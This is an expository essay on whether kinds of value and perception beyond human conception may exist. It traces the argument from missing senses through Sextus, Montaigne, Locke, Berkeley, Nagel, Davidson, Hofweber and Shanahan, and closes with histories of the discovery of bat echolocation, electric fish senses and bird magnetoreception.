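# Kinds of value and perception that humans cannot imagine, and whether what we cannot conceive may still exist

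## What the argument claims and where it began

People born without a sense cannot imagine what it reveals. Someone blind from birth, for example, may know a great deal about colour and still have no idea what red looks like. Several philosophers have concluded from such cases that there may also be qualities, experiences and even kinds of value that no human can imagine, even with all the usual senses. A kind of value here means a basic way of being good or bad in itself. Pleasure is a kind of value on most theories, and knowledge is on some, but the pleasure of a particular meal is only an instance of a familiar kind.

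The argument belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what people can know and on what grounds, and partly to value theory, the study of what is good or bad and why. It opposes concluding that something does not exist because we cannot think of any such thing. An ethicist makes this mistake by deciding that only pleasure, knowledge and friendship are worth having for their own sake because nothing else comes to mind.

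### Sextus's apple

The argument goes back at least to Sextus Empiricus, a physician and Pyrrhonian sceptic who wrote in Greek, probably in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), sceptics of this school had a skill instead of a doctrine. They could oppose any argument with another of equal weight, which led them to suspend judgement and so brought them peace of mind. Book I of Sextus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* sets out ten patterns, or "modes", for producing such oppositions. Elsewhere he credits the modes to Aenesidemus, a sceptic of the first century BCE.

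The third mode concerns differences between the senses. In Patrick's English version, in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism* (1899), Sextus starts with cases where the senses conflict. A painting seems to have hollows and bumps when we look at it but not when we touch it, and myrrh smells pleasant but tastes disgusting. He then takes an apple, which strikes us as smooth, fragrant, sweet and yellow, and asks how many qualities it really has. It may have just those, or it may have only one, which our different organs turn into several, as one breath makes different sounds in different wind instruments. It may also have more, including some that do not affect us.

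To support this last possibility, Sextus imagines someone who from birth has touch, smell and taste but neither sight nor hearing. That person will assume that nothing visible or audible exists, only the three kinds of quality he can perceive. With our five senses, we too may perceive only the qualities our organs can detect, while the apple has others that would affect other organs if we had them.

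Sextus claims only that this is possible, and he has just argued that the apple may have a single quality. He wanted to leave his readers unable to say what sort of thing an apple is, so the missing-sense case only had to be as good as its rivals. The apple was a common example among the sceptics. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (a collection of philosophers' lives and opinions, in a 1925 edition), also uses it to illustrate the third mode, but he goes straight from its colour, taste and scent to the different ways one shape can look.

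Sextus considers the objection that nature has fitted the senses to their objects. He replies by asking what "nature" means, since philosophers disagree even about whether it exists. He argues that nobody can settle their dispute, because philosophers would not accept an uneducated man's judgment, and a philosopher cannot judge a dispute he is party to. This reply will not persuade anyone who has independent evidence about how the senses came to be as they are. Sextus could have pressed harder on the point that even if our senses fit the things we perceive with them, they may not fit everything there is to perceive.

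Some five centuries before Sextus, Aristotle had tried to show this in *De Anima (On the Soul)*. He argued roughly as follows. Whatever an animal perceives by contact, it perceives by touch, a sense we have. Whatever it perceives at a distance reaches it through a medium such as air or water, and an organ made of the same stuff as the medium can receive whatever the medium carries. Such organs are made only of air or water (the pupil is water, the organ of hearing air), and fully developed animals have both kinds. So these animals lack no sense, provided that there is no fifth element and no property beyond those of the four elements of our world.

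Aristotle's conclusion depends mostly on the proviso, and chemistry has long since discarded the four elements. Still, his method was right. He listed what there is to sense and checked the senses against the list, rather than concluding that there is no sixth sense because he could not think of one. A denial based on such a list is as good as the list, and the missing-sense argument applies to it only when someone asks how the list was known to be complete.

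### Montaigne and Locke

The apple appears again in Montaigne's *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1588). Montaigne presents the essay as a defence of Sebond, a Spanish author who had tried to establish the articles of the Christian faith by natural reason. But his discussion of the senses is about how little humans can know.

Montaigne doubts whether humans have all the senses that nature affords. Some animals live complete lives without sight and others without hearing, so a life can seem complete even when a sense is missing. We could not discover that we lacked a sense, because we would have to look for it with the senses we have, and none of them can do another's work. He describes a gentleman, blind from birth or nearly so, who would take his godchild in his arms and praise its pretty face. The man admired the view from a room, rode out hunting, and fired a gun at targets, relying on his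 attendants to tell him whether he had shot high or wide. Montaigne remarks that blind people who wish for sight have learned from others that they lack something. They can name it and speak of its effects without knowing what it is.

As this last remark suggests, the blind man differs from us in having sighted neighbours. If all of humanity lacks some sense, nobody can tell us about it, and we would not even have a name for it. This flaw in the analogy helps the argument, since our ignorance would be deeper than his.

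Montaigne then goes beyond Sextus. He first asks who knows whether we lack some sense, and later asks whether it isn't "likely" that nature contains faculties suited to judging hidden properties, such as the lodestone's power to attract iron. Perhaps a special sense lets the rooster know when it is midnight, or makes chickens fear a sparrowhawk but not a goose. He suggests that we have formed our idea of the truth by consulting five senses, and that we might need eight or ten to be certain of it.

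He moves from "who knows" to "likely" on the basis of new evidence, effects that nobody in his day could explain. He is inferring a hidden cause from a puzzle, so a better explanation can defeat the inference. That happened with the loadstone when physicists worked out the laws of magnetism with needles, coils and mathematics, without having to acquire a magnetic sense.

A century after Montaigne, Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) offered a theory of why a missing sense should leave a gap in thought as well as in perception. Locke held that all our thinking works on simple ideas, which have no parts, such as the coldness or hardness a man feels in a piece of ice. We get them from the senses or from attending to the mind's own operations. The mind can repeat, compare and combine them almost without limit, but it cannot make a new one, just as a craftsman cannot make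 a new particle of matter. Locke says he will grant that a blind man has ideas of colours when someone can imagine a taste or scent he has never experienced.

Locke concludes that if humans had only four senses, we could not conceive of what the fifth detects, just as we cannot now conceive of what a sixth, seventh or eighth would detect. He allows that we may have more than five senses, but says this makes no difference to his argument. He thinks it would be very presumptuous to deny that creatures elsewhere in the universe have additional senses, and says we may know as little of their faculties as a worm shut in one drawer of a cabinet knows of a man's.

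Later in the *Essay*, Locke says it is bad reasoning to conclude that other creatures have no simple ideas unlike ours "because we conceive nothing of them". He compares this to a blind man insisting that sight and colours do not exist, and adds that the blindness of a mole is no argument against the keen sight of an eagle.

### The argument in steps

Put together, and with the later extension to value included, the reasoning comes to this:

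1. A person born blind has no idea of colour and cannot make one out of the ideas that the other senses supply.
2. Nothing in that person's own experience marks the lack. He learns of it, if at all, from people who can see.
3. Colours exist all the same. So if he reasoned "I can conceive of no such quality, therefore there is none", he would pass from a true premise to a false conclusion.
4. If there are kinds of quality that no human sense reveals, all humans stand towards them as he stands towards colour.
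5. So the fact that humans cannot conceive of a further kind of quality does not prove that there is none.
6. What holds for qualities of objects holds also for kinds of experience and kinds of value.
7. So the fact that humans cannot conceive of a further kind of experience or value does not prove that there is none.

The first premise draws on Locke's theory of simple ideas, and the second on Montaigne's point about undiscoverable gaps. Montaigne's gentleman used the vocabulary of sight fluently, so "has no idea of colour" in the first premise must mean something narrower than "cannot talk about colour". The fourth premise is a conditional about how things would stand if such qualities existed, so it leaves open whether any do.

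These authors do not argue for the sixth premise. Sextus and Locke are concerned with the qualities of bodies and the ideas that creatures have of them. Montaigne comes closest to discussing value when he wonders whether some animals have, through a sense we lack, "a life more full and entire than ours". But a further sense might enrich a life just by adding more of the goods we already know. A separate argument is needed to show that values resemble sensible qualities closely enough for the original argument to apply to values.

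### Three conclusions of different strength

The statement that there "may" be kinds of value nobody can imagine can mean several things. The weakest claim is that nobody can rule such kinds out. A stronger claim is that they are probable enough to matter when people decide what to believe or do. The strongest is that they exist. The first claim gives little support to the second. For example, nobody can rule out that a tossed coin will land on its edge, but people ignore this possibility when calling heads or tails.

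By themselves, the cases of missing senses support only the weakest claim. Suppose Anna has been blind from birth in a world full of colour, while Ben has a sense for every quality that exists in his world. Neither notices anything missing or can form the idea of a further quality. If both conclude that there is none, Anna is wrong and Ben is right. Her mistake shows that the inference is not a proof, but it doesn't show whether humanity resembles Anna or Ben. The story of the blind man seems to establish more because whoever tells it can see, and so already knows that colours exist. Nobody knows whether there are qualities that no human can conceive of.

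The second claim requires a premise about frequency or likelihood. One might argue that most creatures with a limited set of senses live among features they miss, and that humans are probably no exception. One would also have to ask how likely humans were to have thought of further kinds if any existed, because that determines whether our failure to think of any counts as evidence against them. The third claim also requires either evidence for some particular unknown thing or a general principle about how much the world contains.

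Sextus stops at the first claim. Montaigne tries to reach the second by adding the examples of the loadstone and the cocks, which are independent of the example of the blind man. Locke starts with the first, writing that it is not for us to determine what other simple ideas there may be, and ends close to the third, writing that what we can reach with our eyes or our thoughts is "but a point, almost nothing in comparison of the rest". He adds a theological premise, that a powerful, wise and good Creator would not have given everything to a creature as slight as man, and a sort of induction, that the great variety in our small corner of the universe suggests more variety elsewhere. A reader without Locke's theology has only the induction, which is not enough. All the variety Locke could point to was variety he could conceive of, and more of the same would not include anything humans cannot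 conceive.

Even the weak conclusion implies that anyone who claims to have a complete list of the kinds of value must support that claim with something other than a failure to think of more.

### Ways of being out of reach

A feature of the world can escape us in several ways. It is *undetected* when nobody's senses or instruments register it. Carbon monoxide in a house without an alarm is undetected, even if the family knows what carbon monoxide is. A feature is *unimagined* when nobody in a given group has called to mind what it would be like. An example is the taste of a fruit that no one at the table has eaten, though they can still wonder about the taste and ask for the fruit in a shop.

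Something is *unconceived* when nobody in the group has thought of it yet. The text message was unconceived in 1700, though a visitor from the future could have explained it to anyone who wrote letters. Something is *inconceivable for us* when minds with human faculties could never think of it, however long they tried. Nobody can give a human example, because giving one would require conceiving of it, but a mortgage is inconceivable for a dog, since no amount of training will give it the concept. The argument from missing senses often starts with something unimagined and ends with something inconceivable. Colour is certainly unimagined for the man born blind, but he can talk about it and knows that others see it, so whether it is also inconceivable for him depends on how much it takes to have a concept.

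The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that suspending judgement on a question requires having considered it. Barack Obama neither believes nor disbelieves that the mother of the entry's author is named Judith, but this does not make him a sceptic about it. Likewise, people cannot suspend judgement about a particular kind of value that nobody has ever thought of, only about whether any such kinds exist.

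A new kind of experience is easy to confuse with a new instance of a familiar kind, because we may be unable to imagine either. Locke observes that most smells have no names of their own, and that we call both a rose and a violet "sweet" though they smell quite different. Someone who knows other smells and smells a violet for the first time experiences a new instance of a familiar kind. If Locke is right, he could not have imagined the scent beforehand, but he knew that it would be a smell. For someone who had never smelled anything, the scent would be a new kind of experience. So being unable to imagine something does not show that it belongs to an unknown kind, and a pleasure that nobody has yet felt would still belong to a familiar one.

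Blindness also combines two lacks that can occur separately. One is the lack of a detector, a means of telling whether some feature is present, and the other is the inability to have a certain experience oneself. A passenger who never gets seasick can see that the man at the rail is suffering, so he can detect seasickness without ever having felt it. A blind person with a device that reads colours aloud is in a similar position. Instruments can make up for a missing detector, as they did with magnetism, but they do not give anyone the experience.

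Experience here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to have a headache or taste coffee, and presumably nothing it is like for a kettle to boil. An unknown kind of experience would be a way of being phenomenally conscious that no human has had, and perhaps none could have. An unknown kind of value might be the goodness or badness of such an experience, or it might be unrelated to experience.

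Whether the argument applies to value also depends on what value is. Value realism is the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels. If it is true, all of humanity could miss a kind of value, as Sextus's imagined man misses everything visible. If value instead depends entirely on what humans care about, it is hard to see how something could be valuable if no human could think of it or respond to it.

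The ancient sceptics also attacked realism. *Vitae philosophorum* records one of their arguments, which starts from the fact that Epicurus thought pleasure good and Antisthenes thought it bad. If whatever anyone thinks good is good, then pleasure is both good and bad. If not, someone has to judge between the opinions, which is impossible because the opposing arguments have equal weight. The argument is meant to show that nothing is good or bad by nature, but it ends with a different conclusion, that what is good by nature is *unknowable*. A realist has to reject the first conclusion but can accept much of the second, as anyone who believes in kinds of value beyond human conception already does.

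## Whether it makes sense to speak of what we cannot conceive

Some philosophers think the sentence "there may be things we could never conceive" contradicts itself or has no meaning. If they are right, nobody has managed to describe a possibility whose likelihood we could assess, so someone listing the kinds of value need not worry about kinds beyond human conception.

### Berkeley's trees

The charge of self-contradiction comes from George Berkeley, an Irish bishop who held that only minds and their ideas exist. In his *Principles* (1710), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, he offers to give up his whole case if anyone can conceive of a thing existing outside every mind. He argues that when we imagine trees in a park with nobody there to see them, we are still thinking of them ourselves, so we have not conceived of trees that nobody is thinking of. By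 the same reasoning, someone who mentions an inconceivable kind of value has already conceived of it.

The usual reply is that Berkeley confuses a thought with what the thought is about. Someone has to be on an empty beach to photograph it, but the picture still shows an empty beach. Likewise, we need a thought to imagine an unobserved tree, but we don't have to imagine the thought along with the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley* add that if Berkeley rejects this reply, he also cannot conceive of anything that he himself is not thinking of at that moment. He would end up believing only in himself and the present, when he wanted to believe in much more.

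Unconceived trees are still an easier case than inconceivable kinds, because we can at least picture a tree. Wreen, in *Berkeley's Master Argument*, considers someone who claims to be conceiving of a stone that nobody has conceived of or ever will. Berkeley would deny that he is. That is correct if the man claims to have singled out a particular stone, since he would then have conceived of it. But he can still believe that there are such stones, and there surely are, deep inside mountains or on planets that nobody will visit. The claim that there may be inconceivable kinds of value is also general, so a person can make it without giving an example.

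Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, draws a related distinction between an object nobody can say anything true about and a fact nobody can state. Such an object seems paradoxical, because describing it that way says something true about it. The unstatable fact is not paradoxical, because we can still say true things about it, including that we cannot state it, just as someone can truly say that a letter contains a message in a language she cannot read.

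On a more charitable reading, Berkeley meant that we cannot form the idea of being unconceived because we have never experienced anything unconceived. This argument depends on a theory he shared with his opponents, that we directly perceive only our own ideas. It also overlooks an ordinary way of getting the idea. When a child first hears about Australia, she learns that it existed before she ever thought of it.

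Even if Berkeley's argument worked, an idealist could still believe in experiences that no human could imagine. Berkeley denies that anything exists outside *every* mind, and an experience that only some other creature has is in that creature's mind.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The charge that such talk is meaningless is harder to answer. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel takes it up in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we *could* conceive, even if nobody has done so yet. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) calls this the conceivability thesis. An exception to the thesis would have to be inconceivable for anyone with roughly our mental faculties. Snow is not an exception, because someone who has never heard of it could still learn to think about it. Nagel thinks the thesis seems "crazily self-important"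 at first sight, and that people hold it only because a philosophical argument leads them to it.

He reconstructs that argument as follows. To say that there may be things we could never conceive, we have to use very general ideas, such as existence and truth. The opponent claims that these general ideas apply only to things covered by our more specific ideas of what can exist or be true. If so, the word "exists" has no meaning in the sentence "something exists that we could never conceive."

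Nagel answers with an analogy to people whose mental age is permanently nine. They know what it is for something to exist, but if one of them said that nothing exists except what people like him could conceive, he would be wrong, because we know of many things that they could never understand. There might likewise be beings who understand things that we could never conceive.

Hofweber gives a version of the argument with a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine aliens who would list facts that humans cannot represent, just as we can list facts that the bee cannot. He adds that the argument doesn't require the aliens to exist, since the facts would exist whether or not anyone listed them.

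The nine-year-olds are a better analogy than the man born blind for one purpose, because they lack the concepts they would need. But neither case shows whether we are in the same position.

Hofweber also explains why people in this position might never notice anything wrong. Suppose the whole numbers, positive and negative, could think but knew only addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations would always give them another whole number. They could state the answer to any question they could ask, and it would seem obvious to them that nothing else existed, although infinitely many fractions lie between each of them and the next. They would discover the fractions only if they learned to divide. Our concepts may form a similar closed system, in which anything we can think about has causes and explanations that we can also think about. The comparison is not exact because, unlike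 the numbers, we can ask a question whose answer we cannot state, namely what all the facts are that we cannot state.

### Edward's objections

One of Edward's three main complaints about Nagel is that Nagel shows why it is natural to reject the conceivability thesis but never examines the reasons philosophers have given for it. Edward compares this to opposing determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

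This is a fair complaint about what Nagel left out, but the example of the nine-year-olds is more than an appeal to intuition. We can use it to test any argument that our general ideas reach no further than our specific ones. If the nine-year-olds could make the same argument about their own ideas, they would reach a false conclusion, so the argument must be faulty. A defender of the thesis needs a reason that applies to us and not to them.

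Another objection to Nagel's opponents is that their argument would fail even if they were right about general ideas. Edward describes a child who knows how to play chess and sees a player resign. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. They use only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", and demonstrate on the board, but the child cannot follow and never will. So a mind can have every concept an explanation requires and still be unable to understand it. In the same way, some truths might be beyond us although we have all the concepts needed to state them.

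Edward is right that something could be inconceivable for us in this way, but this is not much like lacking a sense. In a later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says that the child fails because the explanations are too long to follow. Hofweber sets aside cases that depend only on length, such as the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth, because we could state them with enough time and memory. More time and memory would not give a man born blind the experience of red, and presumably would not acquaint anyone with an unknown kind of value either.

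The remaining complaint is about the word "idealism", which Nagel applies to the conceivability thesis. In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward points out that someone can accept the thesis and still believe that mountains and foxes would exist if all minds disappeared. The thesis implies only that whatever was left would be the *sort* of thing we can conceive.

He also argues that something can depend on minds and still be beyond what those minds can conceive. A philosopher may identify a feature of mental life that people with a mental age of nine could never grasp, even though their own mental lives have it. Our experiences may likewise have features that we cannot conceive. So a kind of value could depend on human minds even if humans cannot think of it, as long as it depends on something other than our thoughts about it.

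### Davidson on translation

Nagel's main example of an opponent is Donald Davidson, another American philosopher. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues against the idea that different groups of people organise their experience with different sets of concepts, or conceptual schemes, and that what is true depends on the scheme. He treats people as sharing a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. People with a wholly different scheme would then have a language whose sentences were mostly true but which nobody could translate into ours.

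Davidson doubts that we understand the word "true" in that description. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that an acceptable theory of truth must imply, as *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* explains, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" for every sentence. If the sentence is German, we get "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. If we could never translate a sentence, we would have nothing to put in the second half. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth, as applied to languages, apart from translation.

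Nagel regards this as the conceivability thesis restated in terms of language, and answers it with the same analogy. Edward objects that Nagel never discusses Tarski, but the analogy can deal with Tarski too. A philosopher among the nine-year-olds could write down Tarski's condition, notice that he has no translation for a theorem of advanced mathematics, and conclude that it makes no sense to call the theorem true. He would be mistaken, because Tarski's condition tells us how to say what makes a sentence true once we can translate it. It doesn't imply that only sentences we can translate are true.

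Davidson's position is stronger if the question is about evidence. The nine-year-olds could see that adults build bridges that stay up, and reasonably guess that the adults' strange talk is often true. But if we heard noises from creatures and could make sense of nothing they did, it is hard to see what would justify calling the noises a language, let alone a mostly true one.

Davidson's claim is compatible with there being senses that humans lack. A blind man who has never seen red can still translate "The tomato is red", and every other sentence about red, into French as well as anyone. If creatures with a further sense learned English, they could give us a word for what they perceived, and we could use it much as he uses "red". Hofweber imagines aliens giving us the predicate "is wallereanesfsa", and suggests that this might be enough for us to represent the property without understanding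 what we were representing.

Hofweber defends a thesis close to Davidson's, that humans can in principle represent every fact, but his argument depends on how words like "everything" work. If a girl wants a unicorn, she wants something, even though no object exists that she wants. "Something" here generalises over ways of completing the sentence "She wants...". Hofweber thinks that talk of facts works similarly. On this account, "We can represent every fact" sums up a series of claims, one for each sentence of our language: that we can represent that snow is white, that we can represent that grass is green, and so on. Each claim is true, so the summary is true, and there cannot be aliens who represent more facts than we do. He grants that if phrases like "that snow is white" instead name things that exist independently of us, we should expect some facts to be beyond us. Which account is correct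 is largely an empirical question about language, and he doesn't claim to have settled it in this essay.

He denies only that the aliens surpass us in representing facts, and allows that they may surpass us in all kinds of other ways. He also excludes from the start whatever words cannot convey about what a feeling is like. So even if he is right, there may be experiences that no human could have or imagine.

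### Shanahan's void

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, also objects to some of these hidden experiences. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that to understand a word we should look at how people use it. Wittgenstein argued that a word for a purely private sensation could have no use in our language, because nobody could check whether a speaker had applied it correctly. Shanahan concludes that talk of consciousness has meaning only so far as it relates to what is public, namely behaviour and the workings of bodies and brains.

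This leaves room for very strange minds. Octopuses are unlike us in body and nervous system, but people who spent years diving with and studying them came to speak of them as conscious. Shanahan also imagines a featureless white cube from the Moon. Scientists discover that its heat patterns are computations that simulate a small world with an agent in it, and engineers find a way for humans to enter that world and meet the agent. People could then argue about whether the agent was conscious, as they have about octopuses. Shanahan applies the same requirement to AI and holds that a chatbot that only exchanges text is not a candidate for consciousness, because nobody can share a world with it.

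Suppose the best scientists tried everything and still found a creature's complex behaviour completely unintelligible. Shanahan thinks it would be a mistake to say that the creature might still have experiences, forever closed to us. In his view, there is no hidden fact about what it experiences, because the language of consciousness doesn't apply to it. On a chart of possible minds, with likeness to humans on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other, the region for conscious minds very unlike ours would be empty. He calls it the "void of inscrutability".

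He names Nagel and the philosopher David Chalmers as his opponents. Nagel, in his discussion of what it is like to be a bat, concluded that there are facts no human language can express. Chalmers holds that we could know everything physical about another creature without knowing for certain that it was conscious. Both are realists about experience, meaning they think a creature's experiences are what they are whether or not anyone else could find out about them. In his Tanner Lectures, Nagel describes appearance and perspective as "essential parts of what there is". According to a review of *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books, Nagel wants us to regard human experiences as one kind among others, including some we may be unable to imagine.

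A realist can reply to Shanahan that he confuses the conditions for using a word with the conditions for a thing to exist. We learn the word "pain" from people who cry out and hold their injured hands, but we can then ask whether pain occurs where nobody could ever detect it. Wittgenstein anticipated this kind of reply in the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he compares it to claiming that we know what "It is five o'clock on the sun" means because it means that it is the same time there as it is here at five o'clock. The words are familiar, but we have taken them out of the circumstances that gave them a use. The two sides disagree about whether "experience" is like "five o'clock", which depends on local arrangements, or like "stone", which applies even to stones that nobody will ever find.

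The realist has a better argument, which reverses the roles. Suppose that alien scholars study humanity for a thousand years and find our behaviour completely unintelligible. We would still have headaches and enjoy music, and the scholars would be wrong to conclude that there was no fact about what our lives were like. Shanahan could answer that *our* word "consciousness" applies to us whatever the aliens make of us. But then the aliens' failure shows only a limit of their vocabulary, and our failure to understand some other creature would show only a limit of ours. This makes it hard to maintain that nothing about such a creature is hidden from us.

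### What each position allows

All these philosophers can accept that there may be kinds of experience and value that nobody has thought of yet. They can also accept that there may be experiences that humans could talk about but never have. Shanahan would add that we must be able, in principle, to meet the creatures that have them and make sense of what they do. If such an experience were good in itself, in a way unlike anything in human life, we could say that it was good but have no idea what was good about it.

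Philosophers disagree about whether there could be kinds of value or perception that no human could put into words. Davidson would deny that it makes sense to speak of truths about them in a language we could never translate, though on Edward's reading he can still accept truths that we could state but never understand. Hofweber denies that there are facts we could not in principle represent. Nagel allows for kinds beyond our words and our understanding, including creatures' experiences that we could never make sense of.

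## How missing and unnoticed senses were found

Biologists have several times discovered unsuspected senses in animals, or unsuspected uses for known senses. People have also discovered, some of them as adults, that they had always lacked an experience others took for granted. These cases are better evidence than Sextus's imagined man without sight or hearing, because they happened and we know how people discovered them.

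### Spallanzani's bats

In 1793 the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that a captive owl crashed into the walls when his candle went out, but that bats flew about in the dark without difficulty. This account comes from History of Information, which quotes a later history of the subject.

Spallanzani suspected that the bats were using some glimmer of light that he couldn't see. *Vespertilio*, an article in an early supplement to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, describes how he tested this. He put small hoods over their heads, and they stopped flying. But a hood of very light material had the same effect, so he blamed the discomfort and not the darkness. He then gummed the bats' eyes shut, covered their eyes with discs of leather, and finally cut their eyes out. The bats could still feed themselves and fly from room to room through a doorway without touching the frame. Spallanzani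 blinded 52 bats from the bell tower of Pavia cathedral and let them go. Early on the fourth day he caught 48 bats there, including three of the blinded ones, whose stomachs were as full of insects as the others'.

He also tested touch by coating bats in varnish and flour paste, and they flew as skilfully as before, according to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*. He concluded that none of the four remaining senses could replace sight, and that bats might have a sense that humans lack.

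Spallanzani argued by elimination. He was willing to accept a sense beyond the known ones, but he trusted bad reasons for ruling out hearing.

*Experiments on bats deprived of sight*, published in English in 1798, describes how the Geneva naturalist De Jurine tested whether bats need their eyes to avoid obstacles. He set up willow twigs six inches apart, and two bats flew back and forth between them without touching any, both before and after he removed their eyes. He then stretched a net with a hole in it across the room. A sighted bat flew straight through the hole, but a blind one stopped short and searched the whole net before finding the hole and passing through without touching the edges.

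Jurine dissected some bats and saw that their organs of hearing were very large compared with those of other animals, so he began blocking bats' ears. In his most informative trial, he filled the ears of a horseshoe bat with wet tinder but left its eyes alone, and it flew tolerably well. When he blinded it too, it hit its head on the ceiling and beat its wings against twigs. Other bats did the same. Evidently, a bat could manage without sight or without hearing, but not without both.

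Some of Jurine's other results are weaker evidence. When he pierced the eardrums of a large horseshoe bat, it dropped straight to the ground and died the next morning, but that might have happened whatever the ears were for. Another bat flew very well with its ears sewn up. Jurine took this to show that pain had not caused the trouble when he bound its ears, but it also counts against his own conclusion, unless the stitches let sound through.

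Spallanzani worried that wax in the ears might simply upset the bats, so he made tiny brass tubes that fitted inside the ear. According to an Oxford University Press account, bats with hollow tubes flew normally, while bats with wax-filled tubes lost their way. Both groups had a tube in each ear, so discomfort could not explain the difference. The bats needed to hear, although neither man could say what they were listening to, since they seemed to fly in silence.

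### A hundred and forty years of delay

Georges Cuvier, the leading naturalist of the day, refused to believe it. He held that bats have a sense of touch fine enough to feel obstacles before they reach them. He had no evidence for this, and Spallanzani's experiments with varnished bats were evidence against it, but his view prevailed for over a century, according to the University of Bristol history. Biologists imagined that special "sixth sense" touch receptors covered the wings.

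Cuvier was right that bats' wings are sensitive, but the touch receptors on them don't detect a wall ahead. Live Science's *Bats Fly By Feel, Too* describes the neurobiologist John Zook's finding that these receptors help bats keep their altitude and catch insects in midair.

The American zoologist Donald Griffin, who eventually solved the problem, thought that Cuvier had made a common mistake. In *The Sensory Physiology of Animal Orientation*, Griffin (1978) uses the term "simplicity filters" for the habits that lead scientists to neglect puzzling facts in favour of simple explanations. He grants that scientists need such habits, because nobody can keep every possible complication in mind. But the habits can rule out true hypotheses in advance. Many biologists still believed in the 1950s that fish couldn't hear, though Karl von Frisch and his students had demonstrated excellent hearing in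 several species by the early 1930s.

Grinnell (2018), who worked in Griffin's laboratory as a young man, continues this history in *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills*. In 1908 Walter Hahn, at Indiana University, counted how often bats hit vertical wires and confirmed that they needed their ears, not their eyes, to avoid them. He placed their "sixth sense" in the inner ear. After the Titanic sank in 1912, the inventor Hiram Maxim proposed that ships detect icebergs by the echoes of low-pitched sounds, just as he thought bats detected obstacles by the echoes of their own wingbeats. In 1920 Hartridge pointed out that low-pitched sound would hardly reflect from obstacles as small as the ones bats avoid, but that very high-pitched sound might.

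Griffin had not read Hartridge. As an undergraduate at Harvard, he heard that the physicist George Pierce had built a detector for the high-pitched sounds of insects, and asked to try it on bats. When he and Pierce pointed the detector's horn at a cage of little brown bats, it registered a steady stream of sound, loudest at about 50,000 vibrations a second. Few people can hear above 20,000. But Griffin and Pierce could rarely detect any sound from a bat in flight, so in 1938 they claimed only that bats *could* make such sounds.

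Griffin then repeated the work with another student, Robert Galambos, and they soon discovered that the horn had to point directly at the flying bat. The bats had been calling all along, but the instrument had missed the calls because it wasn't pointed at them.

Griffin and Galambos next tested whether the bats needed these calls. They hung a barrier of wires across a room, and the bats hit it in 36.5 per cent of their flights, whether or not they wore blindfolds. Bats with blocked ears could no longer avoid the wires. Then the two students tied the bats' mouths shut and sealed them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. These bats could hear normally but were completely disoriented until the seal cracked, even slightly. Bats therefore find their way by calling and listening for the echoes, a method Griffin named echolocation in 1944.

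Many people still doubted it. Sonar was then a new military technology, and Griffin said most people found the comparison with bats "not only implausible but emotionally repugnant", Science News' *Nature offers inspiration, and occasionally courage* reports. The biologist Gareth Jones suggests that others found Griffin's work hard to understand because it concerned things humans can't perceive.

That can't be the whole explanation. Sven Dijkgraaf had no equipment for detecting ultrasound when he independently worked out, in occupied Holland during the war, that bats use echoes. He heard faint ticking as bats flew past his head. Anyone who listened closely could have heard some of the evidence, but people missed it because they had no reason to listen.

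The discoverers of echolocation were also slow to imagine that bats could hunt with it. For ten years Griffin thought bats used it only to avoid collisions, because it seemed out of the question that a small insect could return an echo loud enough for a bat to use. In 1951 he made recordings in the field of bats tracking flying insects by sound. He later wrote that "our scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider, even speculatively, this other possibility". Yet Spallanzani had found full stomachs in blinded bats in the 1790s, a strong hint that bats could hunt without sight.

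Spallanzani had guessed that bats have a sense humans lack, but he was partly wrong, because bats hear with ears, as we do. Griffin notes that rodents and other small mammals can also hear ultrasound. Echolocation is therefore weak evidence for a kind of *experience* that humans cannot have, but strong evidence that an animal can get information in a way that even the best observers don't suspect while watching it.

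### Electric fish and magnetic birds

Electric fish provide a better example of a sense that humans lack. Charles Darwin knew that some fish stun their prey with electric organs, but he couldn't see how these organs had evolved. An early version would have been too weak to stun anything, so it seemed useless. The puzzle was harder because some living fish have organs this weak, many of which produce only a few thousandths of a volt.

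Hans Lissmann found in 1958 that weakly electric fish sense nearby objects using an electric field they produce, as Griffin describes in the same lecture. Objects distort the field, and receptors in the fish's skin register the distortion. Most of these fish are active at night and many live in muddy water, where eyes are of little use. They can detect differences at least as small as a ten-millionth of a volt per centimetre. Later researchers found that the fish also signal aggression and submission by changing their discharges.

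Darwin knew about only half of a sensory system, the organ that produces the electric field. He did not know that anything could perceive the field, so he compared the weak organ with the only electrical ability he knew of, giving shocks.

Sharks have no electric organs but can detect the faint electric fields that other animals give off. A hungry shark will seize a fish buried in mud, where it can neither see nor smell the fish. To check that electricity was the cue, experimenters buried electrodes that produced a field like that of a suitably sized fish, and the sharks attacked the electrodes. This is stronger evidence than blocking a receptor, which may disable an animal in several ways at once, because the field was the only thing about the electrodes that could attract a shark.

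The evidence about magnetic senses is less complete. During the migration season, caged European robins hop in the direction they would migrate, and they change direction when experimenters turn the magnetic field around the cage. So the birds respond to something that humans need a compass to detect. But biologists still disagree about which cells detect the field, so they cannot yet identify the organ responsible, the way Jurine did for bats.

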